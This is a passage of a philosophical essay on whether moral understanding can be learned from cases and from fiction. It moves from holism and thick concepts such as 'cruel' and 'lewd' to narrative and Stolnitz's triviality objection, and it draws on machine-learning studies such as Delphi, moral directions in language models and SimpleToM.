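An example with invented numbers shows how little a learner needs to learn that a reason can count in favor of something in one case and against it in another. Suppose the learner receives moral scores for three situations. P is 1 if someone feels pleasure, S is 1 if a victim suffers, and each is otherwise 0.

| Situation | P | S | Score | P − S | P − S − 2PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
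| Someone enjoys a meal | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A victim suffers and nobody enjoys it | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Someone enjoys a victim's suffering | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Adding the separate weights gives 0 for the last case, as though the sadist's pleasure made up for the victim's suffering. Including the term −2PS, which applies only when both features are present, makes the formula fit every score. Pleasure now has a weight of 1 − 2S, which is +1 when nobody suffers and −1 when somebody does. The learner has therefore handled holism without being given a principle.

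The perfect fit shows little, since three adjustable weights can match any three scores. The formula also fails on a new case. Suppose a woman enjoys a concert while a stranger across town has toothache. P and S are both 1, so the formula gives her −2, the same score as the sadist. To correct this, the learner needs another feature, M, for pleasure taken in the suffering itself. The formula P − S − 2M gives 0 for the concert and still gives −2 for the sadist. But in this version pleasure always counts +1, even when malice outweighs it. Holists and their opponents could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether pleasure ever counts against an act.

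On either reading, the learner has acquired a function that could be written down, so its success at learning from cases does not establish particularism. A particularist can reply that no finite formula covers every possible case. That may be true, but a finite computer program could hardly be evidence for it. The reply also faces an objection from the philosopher Selim Berker, who argues that if no finite rule fixes how reasons combine into a verdict, it becomes hard to say what "counting in favour" means.

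A machine that learned to judge cases well would not prove generalists right either. According to McKeever and Ridge, both sides in the debate agree that a true formula is not yet a moral principle if it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. A formula with billions of weights that nobody can interpret would hardly qualify. A learner might use one to judge new cases well without the moral understanding needed to explain its verdicts.

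### Exceptions in one's own favour

Nussbaum gives priority to perception in her argument for novels, but she does not want people to rely on it alone. In "Why Practice Needs Ethical Theory" (2000), she worries that people who rely on perception without theory will excuse bad behaviour. Petra could tell herself that keeping a confidence matters less when the friend is unwell and she has pupils to think of, and both are real features of her situation.

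Dancy takes this sort of special pleading seriously, because anyone can find some difference between what she is doing and a plain breach of duty. His remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at whether one's case is really so special, though he admits that this can fail. It worked for M, who already suspected herself of jealousy. Petra has no such suspicion and would probably find her excuse as convincing the second time. With a rule such as "speak to your friend first", she would at least notice that she was making an exception. But rules don't solve the problem, because people tailor those too. Dancy points out that a man whose principle is "don't lie to your friends" can lie to strangers and still be consistent.

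### Machines trained on moral cases

Dancy suggested that neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting numerical weights, might help to explain how someone could classify moral cases without principles. Churchland (1998) had already sketched an account of moral knowledge and moral learning in neural-network terms. In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, Guarini (2006) tested Dancy's suggestion by building a network that learned to classify cases without being given principles. Guarini concluded that non-trivial classification might be possible but that reclassification was more of a problem. This limit matters because moral learning often means changing one's mind about an old case, as M did about D. In the later *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, which used networks that read a case in sequence, Guarini was more doubtful that such models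 support Dancy. Judging that one case is more like a second than a third seems to involve several dimensions of similarity, and short contributory principles may be attempts to state those dimensions.

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, was a far larger experiment. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of it. The team started with a language model that had 11 billion adjustable numbers and was already trained on common-sense questions. They trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgements, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. The judgements came from existing datasets and ultimately from paid online workers, mostly educated white Americans. Delphi was not a pure test of learning from cases, because about 478,000 of the items were rulings on rules of thumb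 such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others".

On examples it had not seen, Delphi matched the workers' judgements 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, a leading general model of 2023, matched them 79.5% of the time without any such training. Delphi reached 86.9% with only a thousandth of the training examples, which suggests that much of its ability came from its earlier training on text. Training on a mixture of bare acts and fuller descriptions, such as "speaking loudly in a library", also led to higher agreement than training on a set of bare acts seven times as large (89.7% against 87.1%).

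Like the learner with three cases, Delphi also handled the variation that holists describe, in which a feature's effect depends on its context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. In 259 situations written to test this, added context always moved its judgements in the same direction as people's, though the size of the change matched in only 74.5% of cases. Its designers still expected to find regularities. They took their method from Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect people's judgements on many cases and look for the patterns behind them.

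Delphi's failures were often about which conditions excuse an act. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reported that it had trouble with potentially unlawful acts, such as running a red light, which an emergency might excuse but being in a hurry does not. Its answers could also be erratic about amounts. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reported that it approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to the public website soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and the institute added a disclaimer within days.

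Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias by asking it about 38 human rights for each of 213 groups of people. Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of all combinations, but in about 6% of those involving groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. When the team reworded the statements to say that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned from the same workers both how the world treats poor people and how it should treat them.

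Critics questioned what Delphi's 92.8% score measured. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) pointed out that Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and told Mormons not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Critics also doubted that anyone could define a representative sample of moral situations. Novels would not solve that problem, since novelists choose cases for how interesting they are.

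The team brought principles back in to correct Delphi, which could make mistakes that people rarely make about questions such as whether genocide is acceptable "if it creates jobs". They built a hybrid that checked Delphi's answers against one another and against ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Dancy had picked out Gert's theory as one that holism leaves "looking rather peculiar". The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on strongly charged questions designed to trip Delphi up, and 2.0% lower on ordinary ones. The rules were useful in much the way Nussbaum would expect, as a check on judgements that had gone badly wrong.

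Researchers still rely heavily on Delphi's kind of test. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, and found that most evaluations check whether a model's verdicts match people's on carefully chosen scenarios. A model could pass such a test by learning which answers people give, without understanding why it is acceptable to kill the bear to save one child's life but not to amuse another. Training on verdicts alone also leaves out the reasons, and later work has found that language models learn more from examples that include them.

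## Concepts that describe and judge at once

When M changed her mind about her daughter-in-law, she came to see her as simple and youthful rather than vulgar and juvenile. "Bad" and "good" would have been too general to express what she had discovered. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called such richer concepts "thick". A thick concept, such as "cruel" or "brave", describes and evaluates at once, while thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate but describe very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* quotes Williams's account of thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". People usually have a reason to admire a brave man, but he can't be brave unless he has faced some danger.

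Novels, like any large collection of text, are full of thick words. Whether someone can learn these words without sharing the moral outlook behind them depends on how the words combine description and judgement. "Cruel" and "brave" are standard examples in the debate over this question. "Lewd" is a useful example because many people reject the sexual morality behind it, and "thrifty" is useful because people call much the same behaviour "stingy" when they disapprove of it.

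### Description plus attitude

Hare thought that the description and the judgment in a thick concept can be separated. According to *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, he and the American philosopher Charles Stevenson both held that someone who calls an act by a thick word says that it has certain purely descriptive qualities, and approves or disapproves of it because of them. "Lewd" would mean something like "an overt sexual display, which I condemn for being one".

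Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that accepting certain facts commits a person to a value judgment. Anyone who admits that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must admit that it is rude, and calling it rude condemns it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Hare replied with the example of an insulting word for Germans. It would be absurd if admitting that someone comes from Germany committed a speaker to despising him, so the speaker must be able to state that fact in another word, without the contempt. The same argument applies to "lewd", which is not a slur, because a person can recognise that a dance is an overt sexual display without thinking worse of it.

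Simon Blackburn also favours splitting description from judgement, and thinks that moral criticism depends on it. He objects to men who call grown women "cute" because they admire an infantile, unthreatening manner. He argues that to make that objection, one has to pick out the manner and reject the admiration. He also points out that "frugal" is usually praise but becomes a complaint when said of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality.

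Williams and McDowell held that description and evaluation are fused. People who agree with them can still criticise "cute" by accepting that the word has to do with an unthreatening appearance but denying that any such appearance in an adult deserves admiration. The case for fusion rests mostly on an argument McDowell made in 1981.

### The outsider who tries to learn "cruel"

In his disentangling argument, McDowell imagines someone outside a moral community who tries to learn one of its words. The word could be "cruel".

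1. If "cruel" splits into a description and an attitude, the description alone settles which acts are cruel.
2. An outsider who grasped only the description could then apply the word to new cases as insiders do.
3. But nobody could do that without some grasp of why insiders condemn what they call cruel.
4. So "cruel" does not split in this way.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Margaret Little's examples of acts that might be cruel: kicking a dog, teasing a person who is easily hurt, or forgetting to put a friend on the guest list for a party. A doctor who pushes a needle into a patient's spine may cause more pain than any of these but is not cruel. If the outsider memorised this list in neutral terms, it wouldn't help him decide whether to add a teacher who reads a pupil's love letter aloud to the class. Philosophers call this shapelessness.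 Cruel acts resemble one another, but only someone who grasps what is bad about them can see the resemblance.

McDowell's outsider is an extreme case, someone who doesn't even try to make sense of the community's attitude. McDowell thinks this person would fail to learn the word, but he sees no difficulty in someone learning it without sharing the attitude. Williams likewise allows that an anthropologist could learn how a people uses "chaste", provided she could "grasp imaginatively" the point of the word.

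Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness has anything special to do with values. It is hard to say what all horses, all red things or all painful things have in common without relying on the words "horse", "red" or "painful". "Cruel" may resist neutral description simply because most words are hard to define. McDowell might accept this, since he said much the same about arithmetic. But "cruel" may still differ from "horse" in how it is learned. A child who cares nothing for horses soon learns to recognise new ones from examples, while McDowell claims that examples would not be enough for "cruel". We can't test this cleanly on people, because any child who learns the word has already been hurt by someone.

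### Finer ways to split

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept the third step and reject the first. They agree that evaluation helps to settle which acts are cruel, but they deny that this rules out a split. (They also set aside McDowell's separate claim that no one can codify morality, since it would apply to "good" as much as to "cruel".)

In one of the two patterns they offer, the description only limits the kind of property that makes an act wrong. Adapting an analysis by Allan Gibbard, they suggest that a lewd act is wrong because it has certain unspecified properties that involve exceeding the limits on sexual display. This excludes wife-beating and intellectual arrogance, but it doesn't specify what the limits are. To find them, an outsider has to learn what the insiders think is wrong.

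In the other pattern, the description itself contains a further evaluation. A brave act is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for goods that outweigh it. The Spartans at Thermopylae were brave, on this account, because preserving Greek civilisation was worth more than their lives. Someone who resists a robber demanding "a nickel or your life" is foolhardy. Telling these cases apart requires a view about what is worth dying for.

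Cruelty had seemed harder to analyse. Hilary Putnam pointed out that surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel, while a person who debauches a gifted youngster to stop her fulfilling her talent may be very cruel even if the youngster never feels obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka answer that cruelty means causing something bad, out of desire for it or with indifference to it, and that the loss of a great talent is bad. One could treat "thrifty" the same way. A thrifty woman doesn't spend money on what isn't worth it, while a stingy one won't spend it even on what is.

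Both sides therefore accept that nobody can apply "cruel" to new cases without knowing something about what is bad. They disagree about whether that knowledge consists of separate thin judgements. Elstein and Hurka say it does, because the worth of Greece explains why the Spartans' stand was brave, not the other way round. That seems right about Thermopylae. On their view, the outsider's task is also easier, since a general sense of what people count as good and bad would help with many thick words at once.

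Väyrynen questions whether evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning. He thinks speakers who say "lewd" normally convey disapproval as something taken for granted, not as the main point of the sentence. His evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, comes from people who reject the ideal of chastity. They avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", asking whether she is chaste, and saying that she isn't. If the praise were part of what the first sentence states, the question should not convey it. Speakers can also drop the usual evaluation, as when someone enjoys a carnival but complains that "it just wasn't lewd".

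On the other side, it sounds wrong to call taking the last piece of cake selfish and then add that you don't mean it's bad in any way. Willemsen and Reuter tested flat cancellations of this kind in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, and their results matched philosophers' intuitions. Brent Kyle explains the reluctance over "chaste" differently. He suggests that listeners tend to hear "not chaste" as "unchaste", which people who reject the ideal don't want to say either. The linguistic dispute is still open, but it matters less to someone learning from text. If speakers regularly convey disapproval when they say "lewd", the learner will encounter that disapproval whether or not it is part of the word's meaning.

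### What a novel adds to a dictionary

A dictionary defines "unfeeling" as lacking sympathy, but it gives few cases and little sense of why the word matters. Novelists can supply both, which is roughly what Williams's anthropologist needs. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, the heroine jokes at a picnic about how dull Miss Bates's talk is, and Miss Bates hears her. Emma later protests that it was "not so very bad". Mr Knightley calls the joke unfeeling and insolent, and reminds her that Miss Bates is poor and was once better off. Most readers have been laughing at Miss Bates for hundreds of pages and probably laughed at the joke, so they learn that it was unfeeling by realising that they were unfeeling too.

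*The Shape of Moral Understanding* (2025) argues that moral understanding depends partly on the concepts people have and the language in which they express them. If so, a reader who learns a concept that both describes and judges from a novel gains some moral understanding along with the word. People also learn such concepts from gossip and scolding, which combine cases with evaluations too, and children call each other mean long before they read novels. But a novel can show the act, the motive and the injury together, at a length that gossip rarely allows.

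Novelists can also challenge how people apply a thick concept. Thomas Hardy gave *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* (1891) the subtitle "A Pure Woman", although Tess has had a child outside marriage and many of his contemporaries would not have called her pure. He wanted readers to keep using "pure" as praise but to change their minds about who deserved it. A reader today can learn from the book how respectable Victorians used the word, well enough to predict whom they would shun, without wanting to use it that way herself.

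### Thrifty and stingy in numbers

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) treats thick words as an unsolved problem for machine ethics. One difficulty is symbol grounding, or how symbols become connected to what they stand for. A text-only learner can connect words only with other words. But in the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that these connections reveal a great deal. According to the distributional hypothesis, words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

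Suppose a learner counts how often two words occur near "saved", "admired" and "despised". The numbers are invented.

| Word | saved | admired | despised |
|---|---|---|---|
| thrifty | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| stingy | 8 | 1 | 6 |

Each row is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words are. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when the words share no contexts. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths. Here the sum is 8×8 + 6×1 + 1×6 = 76 and each arrow has length √101, so the cosine is 76/101, or about 0.75. The two words have the same entry for "saved", and without that column the cosine falls to 12/37, or about 0.32.

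Subtracting the second row from the first gives (0, 5, −5). The column for saving cancels out, leaving only the difference between admiration and contempt. This looks like the split between description and evaluation that Hare wanted, but the example makes it easy by giving the description its own column. Nobody knows which columns would capture the description in "cruel", and if McDowell is right, no set of neutral columns could. The counts also record the evaluation as a fact about speakers, so a learner that has them can tell that people despise the stingy but need not share that attitude.

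Language models use long vectors rather than such tables. The vector for each word changes with the sentence around it, but pretraining rewards the models for learning the same regularities.

Real usage contains traces of evaluation that a crude measure of pleasantness misses. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, note that a standard dictionary of word sentiment gives "sunny" and "honest" the same score. They suspected that "truly" would separate them, since people say "truly honest" more readily than "truly sunny". For 45 adjectives, they counted how often "truly" and "really" came before the word in a large corpus of American English, relative to the word's overall frequency, and combined the two rates into one score. Thin words averaged 2.31 and moral thick words 0.99. Words like "sunny", which are pleasant or unpleasant without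 evaluating anyone, averaged 0.25, and "very" showed no such pattern across the groups.

From this score alone, a simple statistical model distinguished evaluative from non-evaluative adjectives with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common class. But the list was short, and the researchers had sorted the words beforehand, partly by intuition. The model misclassified four words, including "cruel". Writers put "truly" before "courageous" in 2.74 of every thousand uses of the word, but before "cruel" in only 0.4 of every thousand. A learner would have to work out what people think of cruelty from other nearby words, such as those describing how they treat cruel people.

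### Moral directions inside a model

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral categories inside 14 language models. They used a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They gave each model about 200 short scenarios per category and recorded its internal activity at the end of each scenario as a vector. To find a direction for care, they subtracted the average vector for the other scenarios from the average for the care scenarios, much as one can subtract the vector for "stingy" from the vector for "thrifty".

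They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven models that had only been pretrained, posts about each concern tended to lie further along the matching direction than posts about ordinary social conventions. The separation was often modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Post-training changed these existing patterns, making care stand out more in one Llama model and all five concerns less distinct in one Qwen model. When the team pushed a model's activity along a direction, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted steadily in the expected way in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

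Learning to predict text is therefore enough to give a model moral categories that affect what it writes. The researchers also take the result as support for the theory that morality has several separate foundations. This second claim is less convincing, because they chose the five categories and labelled the scenarios before looking for the directions. The directions also distinguish moral topics from one another rather than separating description from evaluation. One could test Hare's split by checking whether the vector from "thrifty" to "stingy" inside a model points the same way as the vector from "brave" to "foolhardy". A shared direction would suggest that the model represents disapproval as a separate component, as Elstein and Hurka would also expect.

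### Whether the model is an outsider

A language model is a poor test of McDowell's third step, that an outsider cannot master a word like "cruel". Its training text contains many sentences in which people condemn cruelty, pity its victims and argue about excuses, so it has had more exposure to the insiders' point of view than any anthropologist. Even if it applied "cruel" to new cases as well as a thoughtful person does, the third step could still be true. A fairer test would train a model on text without praise, blame or feeling, and then give it neutral descriptions labelled "cruel" or "not cruel". If that model then applied the word correctly to very different cases, this would be strong evidence against McDowell. Preparing the text would be difficult, since even "gift" and "wound" carry some information about what people want and fear.

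It is more plausible that an ordinary model is not an outsider in McDowell's sense. He requires some attempt to make sense of the insiders' attitude, and whether a model meets this requirement depends on how it gets its answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reserves "principled understanding" for a model that stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact mechanism connecting them. A mechanism that linked the kicked dog to the forgotten invitation, through what the victim suffers and how little the other person cares, would be a good candidate for making sense of "cruel". The directions Yu and colleagues found are too coarse to show whether models have such a mechanism.

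None of this requires the model to share the evaluation, and McDowell never said that a competent user must. Today's reader of *Tess* knows what the Victorians meant by "pure" and rejects their standard. Language models can be more detached still. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that they can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, so the same model might write "lewd" with a vicar's disapproval and then with the carnival-goer's regret. Novelists can do this too and still have convictions of their own, so versatility doesn't prove that a model has none. But it does mean that correct use of a thick word is weak evidence of sharing the attitude behind it. (Whether sharing it would require having something to lose is a further question.)

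Using a word correctly can also mean two things: applying it as insiders do, or applying it to what it actually describes. Väyrynen points out that insiders may be wrong about which things fall under their own words, and a learner that copies them will copy their mistakes. A model trained on the respectable journalism of 1891 would not have called Tess "pure". It could have found reasons to do so in other publications from that year, but mainly in those by people who, like Hardy, disagreed with the majority about how to apply the word.

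## Stories, intentions and the shape of a life

Hardy's case for calling Tess pure depends on her history. Someone who knew only that she had had a child outside marriage would not know what she had intended or what other people had done to her. In chapter 15 of *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that we cannot even say what anyone is doing without placing the action in a story. If he is right, every moral judgement of an act relies on a story, so stories do more than illustrate those judgements.

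### The gardener and the stranger at the bus stop

A man pushing a spade into the ground may equally be digging, gardening, taking exercise, preparing for winter and pleasing his wife, all at once. To find out which of these he primarily intends, MacIntyre asks what would make him stop. His digging belongs to the history of a marriage if he would stop on learning that his wife no longer cared about the garden, but to the yearly cycle of household work if he would carry on until the beds were ready for the frost. Intentions also fit inside one another. Someone at a desk may be writing a sentence, finishing a book and trying to get tenure, and the shorter tasks make sense because of the longer ones.

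The same test applies to Petra. She may have been reporting a worry, protecting her pupils or trying to get Joan's job, and she would have said the same thing to the head teacher in each case. It would help to know whether she would still have spoken if Joan's classes had been certain to go to someone else.

MacIntyre also describes behaviour that makes no sense without a story. A young man at a bus stop turns to him and says the Latin name of the common wild duck. MacIntyre understands the sentence but not what the man is doing by saying it. The man may have mistaken him for someone who asked about ducks in the library. His therapist may have told him to practise talking to strangers, or he may be a Soviet spy giving a password. Any of these stories would make the remark intelligible.

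MacIntyre argues that a purpose isn't enough to make sense of an action without a story. He imagines the young man saying that he was answering a question and, when told that nobody had asked him one, replying, "Oh, I know that." Answering a question is a familiar kind of purpose, but the young man is as baffling as before because nothing that happened earlier fits it.

### From single acts to a whole life

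MacIntyre adds that people are at most co-authors of their own stories, since they join a plot that others began and play minor parts in other people's stories. He thinks a life gets its unity from being a quest for the good life, which he provisionally describes as a life spent seeking the good life. Someone on a quest learns what she is looking for from the dangers and temptations she meets, unlike a miner, who knows what gold is before he starts digging.

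Virtues are partly the qualities that sustain this search, so we have to judge them over a whole life. Hector shows the same courage when he parts from his wife, Andromache, as when he fights Achilles. Someone who is fair only in committee meetings has a professional skill, not a virtue. Children learn which roles exist, and how people will treat them, from stories about wicked stepmothers and youngest sons who inherit nothing. MacIntyre warns that without such stories children would be "unscripted, anxious stutterers", though he allows that they can also learn the wrong things from stories.

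This argument contains three claims that need separate support: that understanding an action requires a narrative, that lives have the form of a narrative, and that living well means living one's life as a story.

### Whether understanding an act takes a story

MacIntyre's examples make a good case that one needs to know some history to understand an act, but it may be very little. To understand the gardener, we need only know that he is digging because his wife likes roses. Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity*, considers the suggestion that making coffee is a narrative because one has to think ahead and do things in the right order, and calls it trivial. Lamarque (2004), in *On not expecting too much from narrative*, likewise argues that almost anything can meet the minimal conditions for being a narrative. He thinks that many more striking claims about narrative either lack good support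 or apply only to special kinds, usually literary or fictional, which are a misleading model for the rest. MacIntyre has therefore shown why a judge of actions needs case histories, but these can come from gossip and court files as well as from literature.

A story can also make an act intelligible without explaining it correctly. Any of three stories would make sense of the young man at the bus stop, and the one about the spy is probably the most satisfying and the least likely. Velleman used the falling statue to argue that an ending can satisfy readers without explaining anything. If Petra lost her job a year later because another friend betrayed her, many readers would feel they had understood something about betrayal, when they had only seen her get what she deserved.

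MacIntyre can accept this, because his own test is causal. He looks for the beliefs that, if they changed, would change the gardener's behaviour. A story that identifies those beliefs explains the digging, but a plain list of the same facts would explain it too.

### Whether lives have the form of a story

Louis Mink, a philosopher of history, held that people tell stories but do not live them. In his view, life has no beginnings, middles or ends, and a hope becomes an unfulfilled hope only when someone looks back on it. MacIntyre replies, "have you never heard of death?" Andromache could mourn Hector before Homer told the story. *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding* (JAGL, 2020), a blog post that reprints this exchange, adds that people also imagine looking back on events before they happen. A soldier leaving for the front may already be imagining how his family will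 tell the story.

Mink can admit that death is real and still deny that it completes a plot. If a man dies in an accident on the way to the post office, his life has ended, but his death may not have completed a story. MacIntyre's example of Thomas Becket, the archbishop whom Henry II's knights murdered, also supports Mink's view more than MacIntyre admits. Medieval monks told Becket's life as a saint's legend, an Icelandic author told it as a saga, and a modern historian told it as a tragedy. MacIntyre says the historian is clearly right, but he gives little argument beyond the fact that Becket and Henry fit Aristotle's description of a tragic hero.

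The claim is more convincing about parts of a life. People make promises and plans, and they know at the time whether they are keeping them. But that doesn't show that a whole life has a single shape. The fact that someone could write a good biography of any person doesn't show this either, since Strawson agrees that dogs and horses can have excellent biographies.

### Whether a good life needs a storyteller

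Strawson argues mainly against the view that living well requires a person to see her life as a narrative. He distinguishes "Diachronic" people, who naturally feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be in the future, from "Episodic" people, who don't. He counts himself among the Episodics. He remembers falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up at him, yet has no sense that this happened to the self he is now. He also lists Murdoch as strongly Episodic, although she was a natural storyteller. The past still shapes Episodic people, much as years of practice shape a musician's playing whether or not she remembers them. M could likewise have become fairer to D and forgotten how she did it.

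Strawson relies mostly on introspection and on what writers have said about themselves. This is weak evidence of how common Episodic people are, but a few who live well would be enough to refute a claim about everyone. Lukić (2024) replies that such cases limit the narrative view of the self without providing a real alternative to it. It is also unclear how far MacIntyre disagrees with Strawson. Strawson notes that MacIntyre's passages about the quest strongly suggest that people must see their lives as stories, but that MacIntyre does not explicitly say so.

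MacIntyre's best argument here is about accountability. Other people may ask Petra at any time to explain what she said to the head teacher, however much she has changed since. But she can owe Joan an explanation without thinking of her life as a quest. Strawson himself accepts that his past has special moral relevance for him now. Living well may therefore require being able to answer for what one has done, which demands much less than living one's life as a story.

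Storytelling can even get in the way. Strawson thinks people who see their lives as narratives nearly always revise them without noticing, though he doubts they have to. The motive need not be vanity. John Dean testified from memory about his conversations with President Nixon, and when investigators found tapes of them, they learned that he was right about people's basic positions but wrong about what they had said. Petra has a stronger motive to revise. She could easily come to remember that spring as the time when she put the children first and stood by a sick friend, and the lemon cake would fit that story well.

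### What an author can tell a learner

Nobody at the school can look inside Petra's mind, but a novelist can write that she wanted Joan's classes and had not admitted it to herself. Such sentences give a text-only learner the motive alongside the act. The learner can then see which motives tend to go with which acts, and how one act can come from several motives. But it gets less practice at inferring unstated motives.

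A machine learning from a novel also has to take the author's word for a character's motive. If a real gardener's wife lost interest in roses, she could find out why he digs by seeing whether he carried on. An invented gardener has no motives beyond what the author wrote or implied. The machine can learn why the novelist thinks gardeners dig, but the novel alone can't show that the novelist is right.

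Authors also choose the consequences of what their characters do. In life, the effects of a lie may spread over thirty years among people who never meet. A novelist can follow those effects in one book and show whether the liar's character stays the same, which makes it easier to learn how harm spreads and what a virtue looks like over a lifetime. But because the author chose the consequences, a novel is weak evidence of how often such things happen.

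Suppose that one in ten betrayals is discovered in real life, but eight in ten are in novels, because discovery makes a good scene. A learner trained to predict novels would give discovery a probability of about 0.8, which is far too high for real life. If half its cases came from novels and half from accurate records, and it could not tell them apart, it would estimate 0.45. Newspapers would not fully correct the error, because they rarely report betrayals that nobody has discovered. Novelists are among the few people who describe such betrayals, though they may have to invent them.

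A machine that learned only from text would also read far more stories about stepmothers and younger sons than any child hears. A child listens to such stories partly to learn her own role. The machine could work out what daughters owe their parents, but it would have no parents who expected anything of it.

### Knowing what Mary believes

MacIntyre argues that we cannot identify an action without getting the agent's beliefs right. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel "theory of mind". *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models that can infer a character's beliefs also use them to predict and judge the character's behaviour. Language models drafted its 1,147 two-sentence stories, and human annotators checked them. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the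 cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | What the character knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
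| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The team added DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, both from 2025, in a revised version of the paper. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is far worse than guessing, so it was making a consistent mistake. It usually condemned characters for ignoring facts that it had correctly said they did not know. In another story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep away. When the team asked it to think step by step, it assumed the neighbour would know or suspect the snake was there.

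The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which novelists use all the time, because the team thought they would make the task easier. When the team put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about the character's knowledge back into the prompt, the model's score rose to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and 84.1% for judging it. This result would be expected if the model had mostly read texts that state beliefs beside the acts they explain. But the team did not vary what the models had read, so this explanation is a guess. It also doesn't explain why the same reminder raised GPT-4o to 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement.

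Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tried to close the gap in three smaller models. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama 3.1 8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its prediction score to 63.2%, and combining the reminder with a little training on related questions and answers raised it to 69.7%. Putting those questions and answers in the prompt, without the reminder or the training, raised the prediction score to 66.0% but lowered the score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. Gu and colleagues had measured the same model at 54.6% on judgement, probably because they collected its answers differently, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

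The team also used a test that follows characters through several scenes as their beliefs, feelings and intentions change. This is closer to what MacIntyre means by a history. The researchers gave the models a table of the correct mental states, so they did not have to infer them. On questions with seven or eight possible answers, Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of the three, improved only from 35.7% to 42.2%, and Llama from 19.7% to 22.0%. The table was not enough for these three models to work out how one state of mind had led to the next, though much larger models may do better.

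## The objection that fiction teaches only truisms

In "On the Cognitive Triviality of Art" (1992), the American philosopher Jerome Stolnitz argued that readers of great literature learn little from it beyond truisms. On this view, a learner could follow every belief and motive in a novel and still come away with only a proverb. Stolnitz was writing about knowledge of every kind, but his literary examples were insights into character and conduct, where literary cognitivists make their largest claims.

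### What *Pride and Prejudice* comes down to

Stolnitz begins with truths that are easy to classify. The inverse square law is scientific, the date of Caesar's assassination is historical, and people learn from everyday life that summer is warmer than winter. Even an atheist recognises "Man is the creature of God" as a religious claim. But nobody can describe a method for reaching artistic truths. Critics often speak of artistic truth but much less often of artistic knowledge, and Stolnitz has never heard of an "artistic believer" comparable to a religious believer.

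Stolnitz then looks for a truth in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, in which Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy take most of the book to think well of each other. Vidmar (2019), in *Literature and Truth*, quotes his two attempts. The first is that stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep apart two attractive people in Hertfordshire in Regency England, which only summarises the plot. To get a truth about the world, he has to drop the setting, which leaves "Stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart". He calls this "pitifully meager". It is also unclear from the novel whether the claim covers all attractive people, most of them or a few.

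According to Conolly and Haydar in *Literature, Knowledge, and Value*, Lamarque thinks the question that cognitivists about art "dread most" is which non-trivial truths they have learned from it. In his view, the best they can offer is usually a numbingly banal generality.

Carroll distinguishes three arguments against learning from art, which concern banality, evidence and argument. *Reflective Equilibrium, Art and Moral Knowledge* (Baccarini, 2010) sets them out with examples. A reply to one may not answer the others.

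### Whether readers already know the lesson

The banality argument has a simple structure.

1. What a reader could learn from a novel is its lesson, a general statement.
2. Readers already know that statement.
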